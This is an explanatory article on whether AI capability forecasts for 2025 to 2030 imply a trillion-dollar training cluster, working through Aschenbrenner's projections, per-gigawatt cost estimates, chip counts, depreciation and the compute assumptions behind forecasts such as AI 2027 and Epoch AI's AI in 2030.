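# The trillion-dollar AI training cluster: whether capability forecasts for 2025 to 2030 imply it, and what limits the build-out

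## What is a trillion-dollar training cluster, and where did the idea come from?

A training cluster is a large group of AI chips networked to train a single AI model together. A trillion-dollar training cluster would cost at least $1 trillion to build. None exists. The idea comes from *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024. The essay projected that the largest training cluster would grow from about 10 megawatts and $500 million in 2022 to about 100 gigawatts and more than $1 trillion around 2030. That cluster would use more than a fifth of the electricity the United States was generating when he wrote.

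Three months earlier, Reuters had relayed a report by The Information, in *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024), that the two companies were planning a project that would include a supercomputer called "Stargate", due in 2028. Aschenbrenner cited that rumor, fitted it to a trend line, and extended the line by two years and another factor of ten.

### What a cluster does, and how people measure it

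An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. A training run is the computation that produces one model. During a run, the chips divide up the data, and usually the model too, since it is too big for one chip. They compute how well the current parameters do on a batch of data and which small changes would do better. Then they pool those changes over the network, update the parameters and start on the next batch. Each round is called a gradient step, and a run repeats it for weeks or months.

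At every step the chips have to exchange a lot of data, so builders pack them close together. Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 AI chips. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and electricity going into AI. Air cannot carry off the heat from an NVL72, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on its chips.

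After a training run ends, the cluster's owner can use it to train another model, run experiments, or do inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

A training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, or FLOP. Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, used Epoch AI's estimates of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 a year later, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. A cluster's speed is measured in FLOP per second. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip that does roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which would give the cluster a peak speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Real runs fall well short of peak. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% of peak for the main stage of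 training on a later chip. At a third of peak, the GPT-4 cluster would take about 93 days to complete a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI, in its *Methodology*, divides a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure for one H100. The unit measures only peak speed, so Nvidia's H800 counts as one H100 even though it has slower memory and slower links to other chips.

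Watts measure how much electricity a site can draw at any moment. One gigawatt (a thousand megawatts) is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). People may describe the same site by its IT power, which is what the computing hardware alone needs, or by its facility power, which adds cooling and electrical losses. By default, Epoch AI takes peak facility power to be 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that own very large cloud data centers) and 1.4 times for everyone else.

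Capital expenditure is money a company spends on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power plants. Running costs, including rent for someone else's chips, are separate, and confusing the two can change a model's apparent price by a factor of twenty.

### The June 2024 table

The projection is a five-row table in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, from Situational Awareness. Each row describes the largest training cluster of its year.

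| Year | Growth since 2022 | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | (GPT-4's cluster) | 10 thousand | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 10× | 100 thousand | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 100× | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | Hoover Dam, or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 1,000× | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
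| 2030 | 10,000× | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

The trillion-dollar projection starts from GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. Public estimates put its cluster at about 25,000 A100s, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, since an H100 is two to three times as fast.

The computing that developers put into leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2-fold, for a decade and a half. At that rate it grows tenfold in two years and 10,000-fold in eight, which turns 10,000 chips into 100 million.

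Aschenbrenner applied the trend to the size of the cluster, but it describes the FLOP in a training run, which can also grow because runs last longer. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, measured the clusters directly and found that the speed of the leading ones grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025. Eight years at that rate gives a factor of about 1,500, not 10,000.

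Aschenbrenner estimated the 2022 cost by taking $25,000 per H100 and assuming that Nvidia's chips make up half the price of a cluster, with the rest going to the building, power, cooling, networking and maintenance. That gives $50,000 per H100-equivalent, or $500 million for 10,000 of them. As a check, he also priced 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour each for two to three years, which gives $440 million to $660 million.

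At $50,000 each, 100 million H100-equivalents would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner reduced this to about $1 trillion by assuming that FLOP per dollar improves by about 35% a year. The result depends on the starting year. Eight years of 35% gains from 2022 would cut the cost elevenfold, to about $450 billion, while six years from 2024 would cut it sixfold, to about $830 billion, which is close enough to $1 trillion for an estimate this rough. The later start is right because $25,000 was the price of an H100, which GPT-4's cluster did not contain. Aschenbrenner also noted that the best AI chips had improved less than tenfold in FLOP per dollar over the previous decade. That is under 26% a year, so his 35% was, if anything, generous. He called these back-of-the-envelope estimates and thought a trillion dollars might well buy three times more computing than the table shows.

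An H100 alone draws 700 watts, and Aschenbrenner cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of about 1,400 watts once the rest of the data center is included. The formula in Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) multiplies 700 watts by 1.82 for the other server hardware and by 1.14 for cooling and losses, which gives about 1,450 watts. Aschenbrenner expected modest gains in efficiency, so he rounded down to 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent in every row of his table. At that rate, 100 million H100-equivalents need 100 gigawatts. Running for a year, they would use 876 terawatt-hours, compared with total American electricity production of about 4,250 a year.

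The table's weakest point is that each dollar buys 35% more computing every year while the electricity per operation never falls. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading machines rose 34% a year, almost exactly the rate Aschenbrenner assumed for computing per dollar. As a result, the table's cost per gigawatt falls from $50 billion in 2022 to $10 billion in 2030, while Epoch AI now puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. A trillion-dollar cluster may therefore be quite different from one that draws 100 gigawatts.

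### Why he priced the whole cluster

Many people put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million. Aschenbrenner called this a mistake, because it covers only the rent on the chips for the few months of the run. Nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months, because someone has to build it first. A developer also needs the chips for much more than the flagship run, including trial experiments, failed runs and other models.

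*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, and that the training run cost about $40 million, counting electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. At the same ratio, training a flagship model on a trillion-dollar cluster would cost roughly $50 billion. Cottier and colleagues recommend using the purchase price to judge how much capital a newcomer needs and could lose, and the smaller figure to assess the economics of training and selling models over several years. Their $800 million covers only servers and networking, yet it exceeds Aschenbrenner's $500 million for everything, so his first row may be too low.

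Later evidence supports his view that the flagship run is a small part of computing spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which final training runs took 9.6%. Two Chinese developers had to disclose their spending when they went public, and final runs took 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These figures imply that total spending was roughly four to ten times the spending on final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, but they counted only the work on one model, not a company's whole research program.

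This is good evidence for counting more than the flagship run, but weaker evidence for counting one giant cluster, since a developer could do many of its experiments on smaller clusters elsewhere and use the big one only for the flagship run.

### Four things the phrase can mean

On the narrowest reading, the cluster is a single site. Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus. They extended their trends for such systems to June 2030 and projected a leading system with 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. Its computing capacity would equal about 20 million H100s, a fifth of the figure in Aschenbrenner's last row, for a fifth of the money and less than a tenth of the power. Pilz and colleagues note that 9 gigawatts is more than any existing industrial facility uses, and suggest that developers may respond by spreading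 a training run over several locations.

Several sites can form one training cluster if fast links join them and they train one model together. Aschenbrenner allowed for this in a footnote, where he called it a key uncertainty and remarked that the power would be a lot easier to find across 100 locations than in one. The industry has since moved that way. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on "scale-across" networks to connect sites in different regions. Epoch AI had expected training at a single site to remain the norm for a couple of years, partly because links between sites add points of failure.

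A developer's fleet is all the chips it can use for training, experiments and customers, and only part of it works on any one model. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. When Aschenbrenner was writing, Meta had ordered 350,000 H100s, and about 45,000 of them were in its largest training clusters.

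*Situational Awareness* has a separate table for the whole industry's annual investment in AI, which readers easily confuse with the cost of a single cluster. Investment in that table rises from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. By these numbers, the trillion-dollar cluster would absorb about an eighth of investment in 2030. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast the same month, Aschenbrenner stressed that the 100-gigawatt figure was "just the training cluster", with chips for inference on top. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that capital expenditure on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. That spending is spread over many companies and hundreds of sites, so it does not mean that anyone is close to owning a trillion-dollar cluster.

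A bet on the projection has to specify which of these meanings it uses. One such bet is *$1T AI training cluster before 2031?* on Manifold, a site where users trade on questions about the future. Its $1 trillion threshold covers the computers, buildings, cooling and networking, in nominal dollars, but not the power plant. The computers must be on one network and training one model, but they need not synchronize at every gradient step, so a cluster spread over several sites can qualify. Neither a fleet nor a year of industry spending qualifies.

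The rules also subtract depreciation, so a developer would have to spend more than a trillion dollars to qualify. Cottier and colleagues estimate that AI chips lose about 28% of their value each year. If a developer spent $250 billion a year on one cluster for four years, and the whole cluster lost value at that rate, it would be worth about $660 billion on the day of the last purchase. Leaving out the power plant matters less. Aschenbrenner estimated that gas plants for 100 gigawatts would cost about $100 billion.

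Any set of rules will leave some cases unclear. One trader on Manifold expects trouble if developers train asynchronously across data centers, because it becomes hard to say where one cluster stops. In asynchronous training, each site works ahead on its own copy of the model and merges results only now and then. A companion Manifold question, *100GW AI training run before 2031?*, is about power instead of dollars, and whether a training run for a single model will draw at least 100 gigawatts, including cooling, for most of its length. If chips keep getting more efficient, a developer could reach the trillion-dollar threshold and still fall far short of 100 gigawatts.

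## How many gigawatts and chips would a trillion dollars buy?

The last row of Aschenbrenner's table gives 100 gigawatts for about $1 trillion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. That is less than the cost of a data center without its computers. In October 2026 the research firm Bernstein put the land, shell, electrical gear and cooling for a one-gigawatt AI data center at about $12.7 billion, according to Eastmoney's *海外研选* (2026), a Chinese digest of the firm's research. With the computers, recent estimates run from about $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. At those prices a trillion dollars buys 20 to 33 gigawatts, and 100 gigawatts costs $3 trillion to $5 trillion.

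Chips do more arithmetic per dollar every year, so a buyer who waited until 2030 might still get close to the 100 million H100-equivalents in the table.

### The price of a gigawatt

Published prices differ partly because people mean different things by a gigawatt. Besides IT power and facility power, Epoch AI distinguishes server power, which leaves out equipment such as the switches between servers. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a typical site cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Its figure per gigawatt of IT power is $38 billion. The comparison with Aschenbrenner requires facility power, because his figure of one kilowatt per H100 covered the whole data center.

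*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported that Bernstein's estimate at about the same time was $35 billion per gigawatt. Most of the gap between this and Epoch AI's estimate comes from how many servers each assumes a gigawatt can support. Epoch AI's two prices imply that servers draw about 68% of a site's peak power, while Bernstein assumes 78%. Multiplying Epoch AI's $44 billion by Bernstein's share gives $34 billion, so the two agree closely on the price of a building full of servers.

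Estimates for newer hardware are higher. In October 2026 Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of facility power costs $39.5 billion with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, which began shipping in August, and $39.0 billion with the seventh generation of Google's in-house AI chip, the TPU, compared with $36.5 billion for Nvidia's older GB200. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, priced a 200-megawatt campus of Nvidia's GB300 racks at $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

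Bank of America's figure is much higher, at $49 million per megawatt of computing capacity, according to ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026), probably because computing capacity here means IT power. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus has about 167 megawatts of IT power, so it also costs $49 billion per gigawatt on that basis.

The highest estimates come from Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to a sponsored article in The Information, and the company gave a range of $50 billion to $60 billion on an earnings call in August 2025. Bernstein thought Nvidia was anticipating more expensive generations of chips. A year later, in NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt had grown from about $18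 billion with the H100's generation to $25 billion with the next, Blackwell, and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Adding Bernstein's $12.7 billion for everything outside the racks gives about $53 billion. But Kress's figure assumes a customer buys Nvidia's whole range, including separate processors for inference. Bernstein estimates that all the computing hardware in a gigawatt of Rubin costs only $26.8 billion, so Nvidia's numbers are better read as a ceiling.

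| Estimate | Hardware | Power measured | Cost per GW | $1 trillion buys | 100 GW costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, 2030 row | not specified | facility | $10 billion | 100 GW | $1 trillion |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | typical site | facility | about $30 billion | 33 GW | $3.0 trillion |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | Google TPU v7 | facility | $39.0 billion | 26 GW | $3.9 trillion |
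| Bernstein, October 2026 | Nvidia Vera Rubin | facility | $39.5 billion | 25 GW | $4.0 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | Nvidia GB300 | facility | $41 billion | 24 GW | $4.1 trillion |
| Bank of America, October 2026 | not specified | IT | $49 billion | 20 GW | $4.9 trillion |
| Jensen Huang | not specified | not stated | up to $50 billion | 20 GW | $5.0 trillion |

For hardware on sale in late 2026, the best single figure is about $40 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so a trillion dollars would buy about 25 gigawatts. Cheaper chips would not close the gap with the 2024 table. Bernstein estimated in 2025 that Nvidia's gross profit made up about 29% of all spending on an AI data center. Without that profit, a gigawatt would still have cost about $25 billion.

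The choice of chip matters little to the price of a gigawatt. One of Google's TPU systems costs $2.69 million and a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin costs $7.52 million, but the TPU system draws about 80 kilowatts and the Rubin rack about 220. A gigawatt site therefore needs 9,783 of Google's systems, for $26.3 billion, or 3,557 of Nvidia's, for $26.8 billion. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, lowers the total cost of a gigawatt to $34.6 billion, but OpenAI designed it for inference, so it has little bearing on a training cluster.

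### Where the money goes

Multiplying Bernstein's price for each part of a Rubin rack by 3,557 racks, and adding its figures for the rest of the site, gives the following split.

| Part | Cost per GW of facility power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors, without their memory | $14.1 billion | 36% |
| Memory and storage | $6.4 billion | 16% |
| Networking | $4.2 billion | 11% |
| Other rack hardware, including ordinary processors | $1.7 billion | 4% |
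| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion | 11% |
| Electrical equipment | $3.2 billion | 8% |
| Cooling, inside and outside the racks | $2.2 billion | 5% |
| Other mechanical and electrical work | $3.2 billion | 8% |

About two-thirds of the money goes on computing hardware. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus has almost the same split, with $5.6 billion for computers, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure.

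Processor prices have risen most. Bernstein puts a Rubin GPU at about $55,000, compared with just under $30,000 for the GPU in a GB200. Aschenbrenner used $25,000 for an H100. Each new GPU does far more work, so the higher price does not make computing more expensive.

Memory prices have gone up without any such benefit to the buyer. By May 2026, flash storage prices had risen 11.3-fold from their April 2023 low, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Kress told investors in August that the increases had exceeded Nvidia's expectations and were heading higher. Nvidia is absorbing part of the cost and expects its gross margin to fall from 75% to a low of 71% to 72%, but it is also raising its prices from early 2027.

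Bernstein's figures seem to contradict this, because its estimate for a gigawatt of Rubin fell from $47.3 billion in June to $39.5 billion in October. Little of that drop was a real fall in prices. The estimate for one rack fell by about $1.6 million, of which roughly $1.1 million came from assuming much less flash storage and leaving out external storage. Another $0.4 million came from cutting the forecast price of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside each processor, from $48 to $30.60 per gigabyte. Bernstein raised its price assumptions for ordinary memory and flash. A developer that wants the missing storage would have to add its cost to the estimate, and Bernstein warns that memory prices are changing fast enough to put its model out of date soon.

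Bernstein also cut its estimate for everything outside the racks from about $15 billion per gigawatt to $12.7 billion. But it now estimates that the cooling hardware inside a Rubin rack costs about $102,000, double the figure for a GB200 rack, because the newer rack puts out more heat.

These estimates don't cover a full power station, though Bernstein's 2025 breakdown allots about 6% of the total, or roughly $2 billion per gigawatt, to generators and turbines. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for power infrastructure is the same. Epoch AI modeled a one-gigawatt site that draws all its electricity from the grid, and notes that generating it on site would probably raise the construction cost. Aschenbrenner priced gas plants at about $1 billion per gigawatt. Even at three times that price, they would add less than a tenth to the total cost, so the greater difficulty is obtaining power.

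### A check against real loans

Most of these estimates come from analysts' models, but they can be checked against lending for the chips and data centers that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, will use. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease, and about $15.2 billion to build five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity.

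The equipment loan comes to at most $34.5 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein estimates TPU hardware at $26.3 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The TPU systems draw only 78% of that power, so the hardware comes to about $33.6 billion per gigawatt of system power. The two figures are close if the loan's gigawatt refers to system power, which is how equipment buyers would probably count it.

The building loans average $10.6 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity but vary a lot. The loan for the Abernathy site was $1.3 billion for 168 megawatts, or $7.7 billion per gigawatt, while those for River Bend and Meridian Arc were each about $13.3 billion per gigawatt. The loans probably understate what the buildings cost, since developers usually put in some of their own money.

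The equipment and building figures add up to about $45 billion per gigawatt of IT power. With facility power at 1.2 times IT power, that is about $38 billion per gigawatt of facility power, very close to Bernstein's $39.0 billion for TPUs. The equipment figure is too high, because the loan covers more than a gigawatt, and the building figure is too low. These errors partly cancel, so the close match may be somewhat lucky, but the true cost can't be anywhere near $10 billion per gigawatt.

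### From gigawatts to computing power

The amount of computing a gigawatt supports depends on the age and make of the chips. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, a site belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and its IT power at 946 megawatts, which works out to 1.16 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Its forecast for Hyperion, the site Meta is building in Louisiana, is 3.7 million H100-equivalents on 1,676 megawatts in January 2028, or 2.2 million per gigawatt.

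Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents on 139 megawatts in September 2024, or 0.72 million per gigawatt. The figure triples by Hyperion, a little over three years later. That is a gain of about 40% a year, slightly faster than the 34% that Pilz and colleagues measured for leading machines.

The make of chip matters as well as the date. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which runs on Amazon's own chips, had 690,000 H100-equivalents on 910 megawatts in March 2026. That is 0.76 million per gigawatt, a third less than Colossus 2 had a few months later. A trillion dollars spent on one company's chips could therefore buy much less peak speed than the same sum spent on another's, even at the same price per gigawatt.

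Bernstein's hardware figures support the forecast for Hyperion. A Rubin rack does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell rack. It draws about 220 kilowatts, against 142 for a rack of GB300s, the latest Blackwell version, so it does about 2.3 times as much per watt. Colossus 2 uses Blackwell chips, and multiplying its computing power per gigawatt by 2.3 gives about 2.6 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, a little above the Hyperion forecast.

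To get from there to dollars, the price has to be per gigawatt of IT power too. Bernstein assumes that facility power is 1.15 times IT power, which turns its $36.5 billion for the GB200 into $42 billion, and its $39.5 billion for Rubin into $45 billion. A trillion dollars then buys the following:

- At Colossus 2's density and the GB200's price, 24 gigawatts of IT power and about 28 million H100-equivalents, at $36,000 each.
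- At Hyperion's density and Rubin's price, 22 gigawatts of IT power and about 49 million H100-equivalents, at $21,000 each.

The projection was for 100 million, at $10,000 each. A trillion dollars would buy about a quarter of that number with the chips in today's largest sites, and about half with the chips due to fill the largest sites in early 2028.

H100-equivalents count only peak arithmetic, which Nvidia argues understates the performance of its new systems. Kress said that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the best Blackwell systems. Her comparison also covered the cost of tokens, the pieces of text a model produces when it answers requests, so it is more relevant to inference than to training. For a training cluster, the gain of about 2.3 times in arithmetic per watt is the safer guide.

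### Waiting for better chips, and paying for old ones

A trillion dollars would buy about 49 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, but Aschenbrenner's projection is for 2030. If computing per dollar improves by 35% a year, as he assumed, the same money would buy about 104 million by the middle of 2030. At 26% a year, the upper limit of what he found for the previous decade, it would buy about 87 million. His trillion dollars and his 100 million chips may therefore be compatible. The price of a gigawatt has stayed between $30 billion and $50 billion while each gigawatt has supported more computing, so most of the improvement in computing per dollar has come from more computing per watt. If that continues, the cluster would draw about 25 gigawatts, not the 100 he projected.

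The latest generation supports the faster rate. At Bernstein's prices, a Rubin rack costs 1.8 times as much as a GB200 rack and does 3.5 times as much arithmetic, so it provides 1.9 times as much computing per dollar. The racks came out less than two years apart, so the gain was nearly 40% a year or more. Gains could slow if memory keeps getting more expensive or if Nvidia raises prices to keep more of the value of each improvement.

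A developer would spread the trillion over several years rather than spend it all in a single month of 2030. Suppose it spent $250 billion at the start of each year from 2027 to 2030, and computing per dollar improved by 35% a year. The purchases would add up to about 60 million H100-equivalents, fewer than if it bought everything in 2030, because the chips bought early would be older and more expensive for the computing they provide. The older chips would also take up electricity and floor space that newer chips would use more efficiently.

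Depreciation affects the value of the cluster more than its size. Cottier and colleagues estimated that chips lose 28% of their value a year, but applying that rate to the whole cluster would overstate the loss, because nearly a third of the money goes to land, buildings and equipment that last much longer. If those lose 5% a year, a trillion dollars spent in this way leaves a cluster worth about $740 billion on the day of the last purchase. The developer would have to spend about $1.35 trillion over the four years to own a trillion dollars' worth.

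The yearly cost of owning and running such a cluster depends on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI estimates it at $8.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power for GB200 systems, including the cost of capital. The estimate rises to about $13 billion if the computers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. A trillion dollars buys 24 gigawatts at GB200 prices, and owning and running that much would cost about $200 billion a year, within a range of $170 billion to $310 billion. It is unclear which end of the range is right, and companies assume different lifetimes in their accounts. Google writes its servers off over six years, Amazon over five, and Meta over four to five.

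Electricity is a small part of the cost. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is expensive for an industrial user, power for a gigawatt site running all year costs $1.3 billion. Writing off the $39.5 billion cost of a Rubin site over six years comes to $6.6 billion a year.

When the chips wear out or become outdated, the owner can keep the building and replace only the computers. Refilling a gigawatt site with Rubin racks costs about $26.8 billion, so a trillion dollars spent only on new computers would fill 37 gigawatts of existing sites. Nvidia expects the OpenAI campus planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, to go through several such upgrades over 20 years. But Van Nieuwerburgh points out that many existing data centers cannot take modern AI racks without extensive refitting. A hall designed for 142-kilowatt racks would need new cooling and wiring to hold 220-kilowatt racks.

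## Do the capability forecasts depend on a cluster that large?

The forecasts mostly do not depend on a trillion-dollar cluster. The best-known forecasts of AI that can match human researchers put it around 2027, years before anyone could finish such a cluster. The computing they assume would fit in clusters costing about $100 billion or less. Forecasts that run into the 2030s depend much more on continued growth in computing power, but even in those, a developer's total computing power matters more than the size of its largest cluster.

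Part of the confusion is that people can mean different things when they say a capability forecast implies the trillion-dollar cluster. They may mean that AI cannot reach the capability without the cluster, or that AI with that capability would earn so much that some company would build the cluster. Or they may mean only that both predictions extend the same trend in computing power, so anyone who trusts one has a reason to trust the other.

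If the capability requires the cluster, a shortage of electricity or money would delay the capability. If the capability generates the money to build the cluster, the capability comes first, and a shortage would not undermine its forecast. If the two forecasts only rest on the same trend, a break in that trend would weaken both, and the effect on the capability forecast would depend on how much of AI's progress has come from computing power rather than better software.

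### Forecasts for 2027

In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He reached that date by adding up gains since GPT-4. Larger training runs and better algorithms would each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year. Changes such as giving models tools and letting them work as agents, which he called "unhobbling", would add roughly as much again. In his table, the largest cluster of 2027 would fall between the rows for 2026 and 2028, at about 3 million H100-equivalents.

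In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any cognitive work a person can, would probably need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less. He saw the trillion-dollar cluster as being for training and running superintelligence, or for AGI if it turned out harder than he expected.

He did argue that more capable AI would earn enough to pay for the cluster. OpenAI's revenue was doubling every six months, and by extending that trend he expected a large technology company to be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about the middle of 2026. It would be enough for a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers to spend $100 a month each on an AI add-on. Companies would then invest hundreds of billions of dollars each, and AI that could automate even part of the world's white-collar work would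 justify a trillion-dollar investment. He also relied on the shared trend, since his table and his capability forecast both use growth of half an order of magnitude a year.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They dated these events by the year they thought most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later. In a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much computing the leading company would have. The last column below multiplies Dean's figures for the world's stock of AI chips, the leader's share of that stock, and the fraction of that share used for training.

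| Model in the scenario | Training period | Training compute | H100-equivalents at work on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.24 million |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.65 million |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.9 million |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | a further 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.3 million |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | a further 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.9 million |

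Dean expected an H100-equivalent to cost $15,000 in 2027, so the last of these clusters would cost about $43 billion. That price was optimistic. At the $21,000 to $36,000 that Bernstein's estimates imply for recent hardware, the cluster would cost about $60 billion to $100 billion. It would also be a little smaller than what Meta is due to have at Hyperion in early 2028.

The leader's fleet in the scenario is about five times larger, at 15 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2027. It draws about 10 gigawatts by December, so at $40 billion per gigawatt it would cost about $400 billion. In Dean's forecast, the world's stock reaches 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, the number Aschenbrenner put in one cluster in 2030.

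The scenario reaches superintelligence with so little training because most of the progress in 2027 comes from software. Dean has the company stop large pre-training runs, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text, and devote nearly all its training to further developing the 2026 model. The best model shrinks from about 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while its research ability rises from that of a median human researcher to far beyond any human's.

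Also, in Dean's projections, the leader can afford the fleet partly because its AI is already so good. Its revenue rises from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, while its yearly spending on computing rises from $6 billion to $100 billion. Dean says these figures depend far more on the scenario's rapid progress than the estimates of chip production do.

Progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced the scenario and regularly revises its forecast dates.

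*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Their favorite method extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, and does not use chip counts or spending. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the method gives a date of May 2028.

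Three months later the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. All of them now think it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

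Their simpler methods extend trends in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), in the speed-up that AI companies' employees report, and in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. These methods give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. AI forecast for next year can't depend on a cluster that would take years to build. In 2027, developers will mostly use chips that they already have or that are on their way to sites now under construction.

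These forecasts still depend on computing in a weaker sense. They extend trends from a period when the leading developers were adding chips very quickly, so they assume that developers will keep adding chips at roughly that pace through 2027. They don't require the pace to last until 2030.

### A forecast for 2030, converted into chips

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, is the clearest example of a capability forecast based on a trend in computing power. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest training run of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times as much as the leading models of 2025 used. The cluster for that run would cost about $200 billion.

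Epoch AI then extrapolated AI's scores on existing tests to estimate what such models could do. It expected AI to solve SWE-bench, a set of well-defined software problems, in 2026, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as early as 2027. By 2030 it expected AI to write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. It presented these forecasts as a minimum.

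Epoch AI declined to date AGI this way because tests may leave out the things AI finds hardest, and extending a trend can't show when AI will gain a skill on which it has not begun to improve. Its example of such a skill was proving a substantial new theorem without help. AI systems did that in 2026, about four years before the $200 billion cluster was due. The forecast was too cautious on this point, and the capability did not require the cluster.

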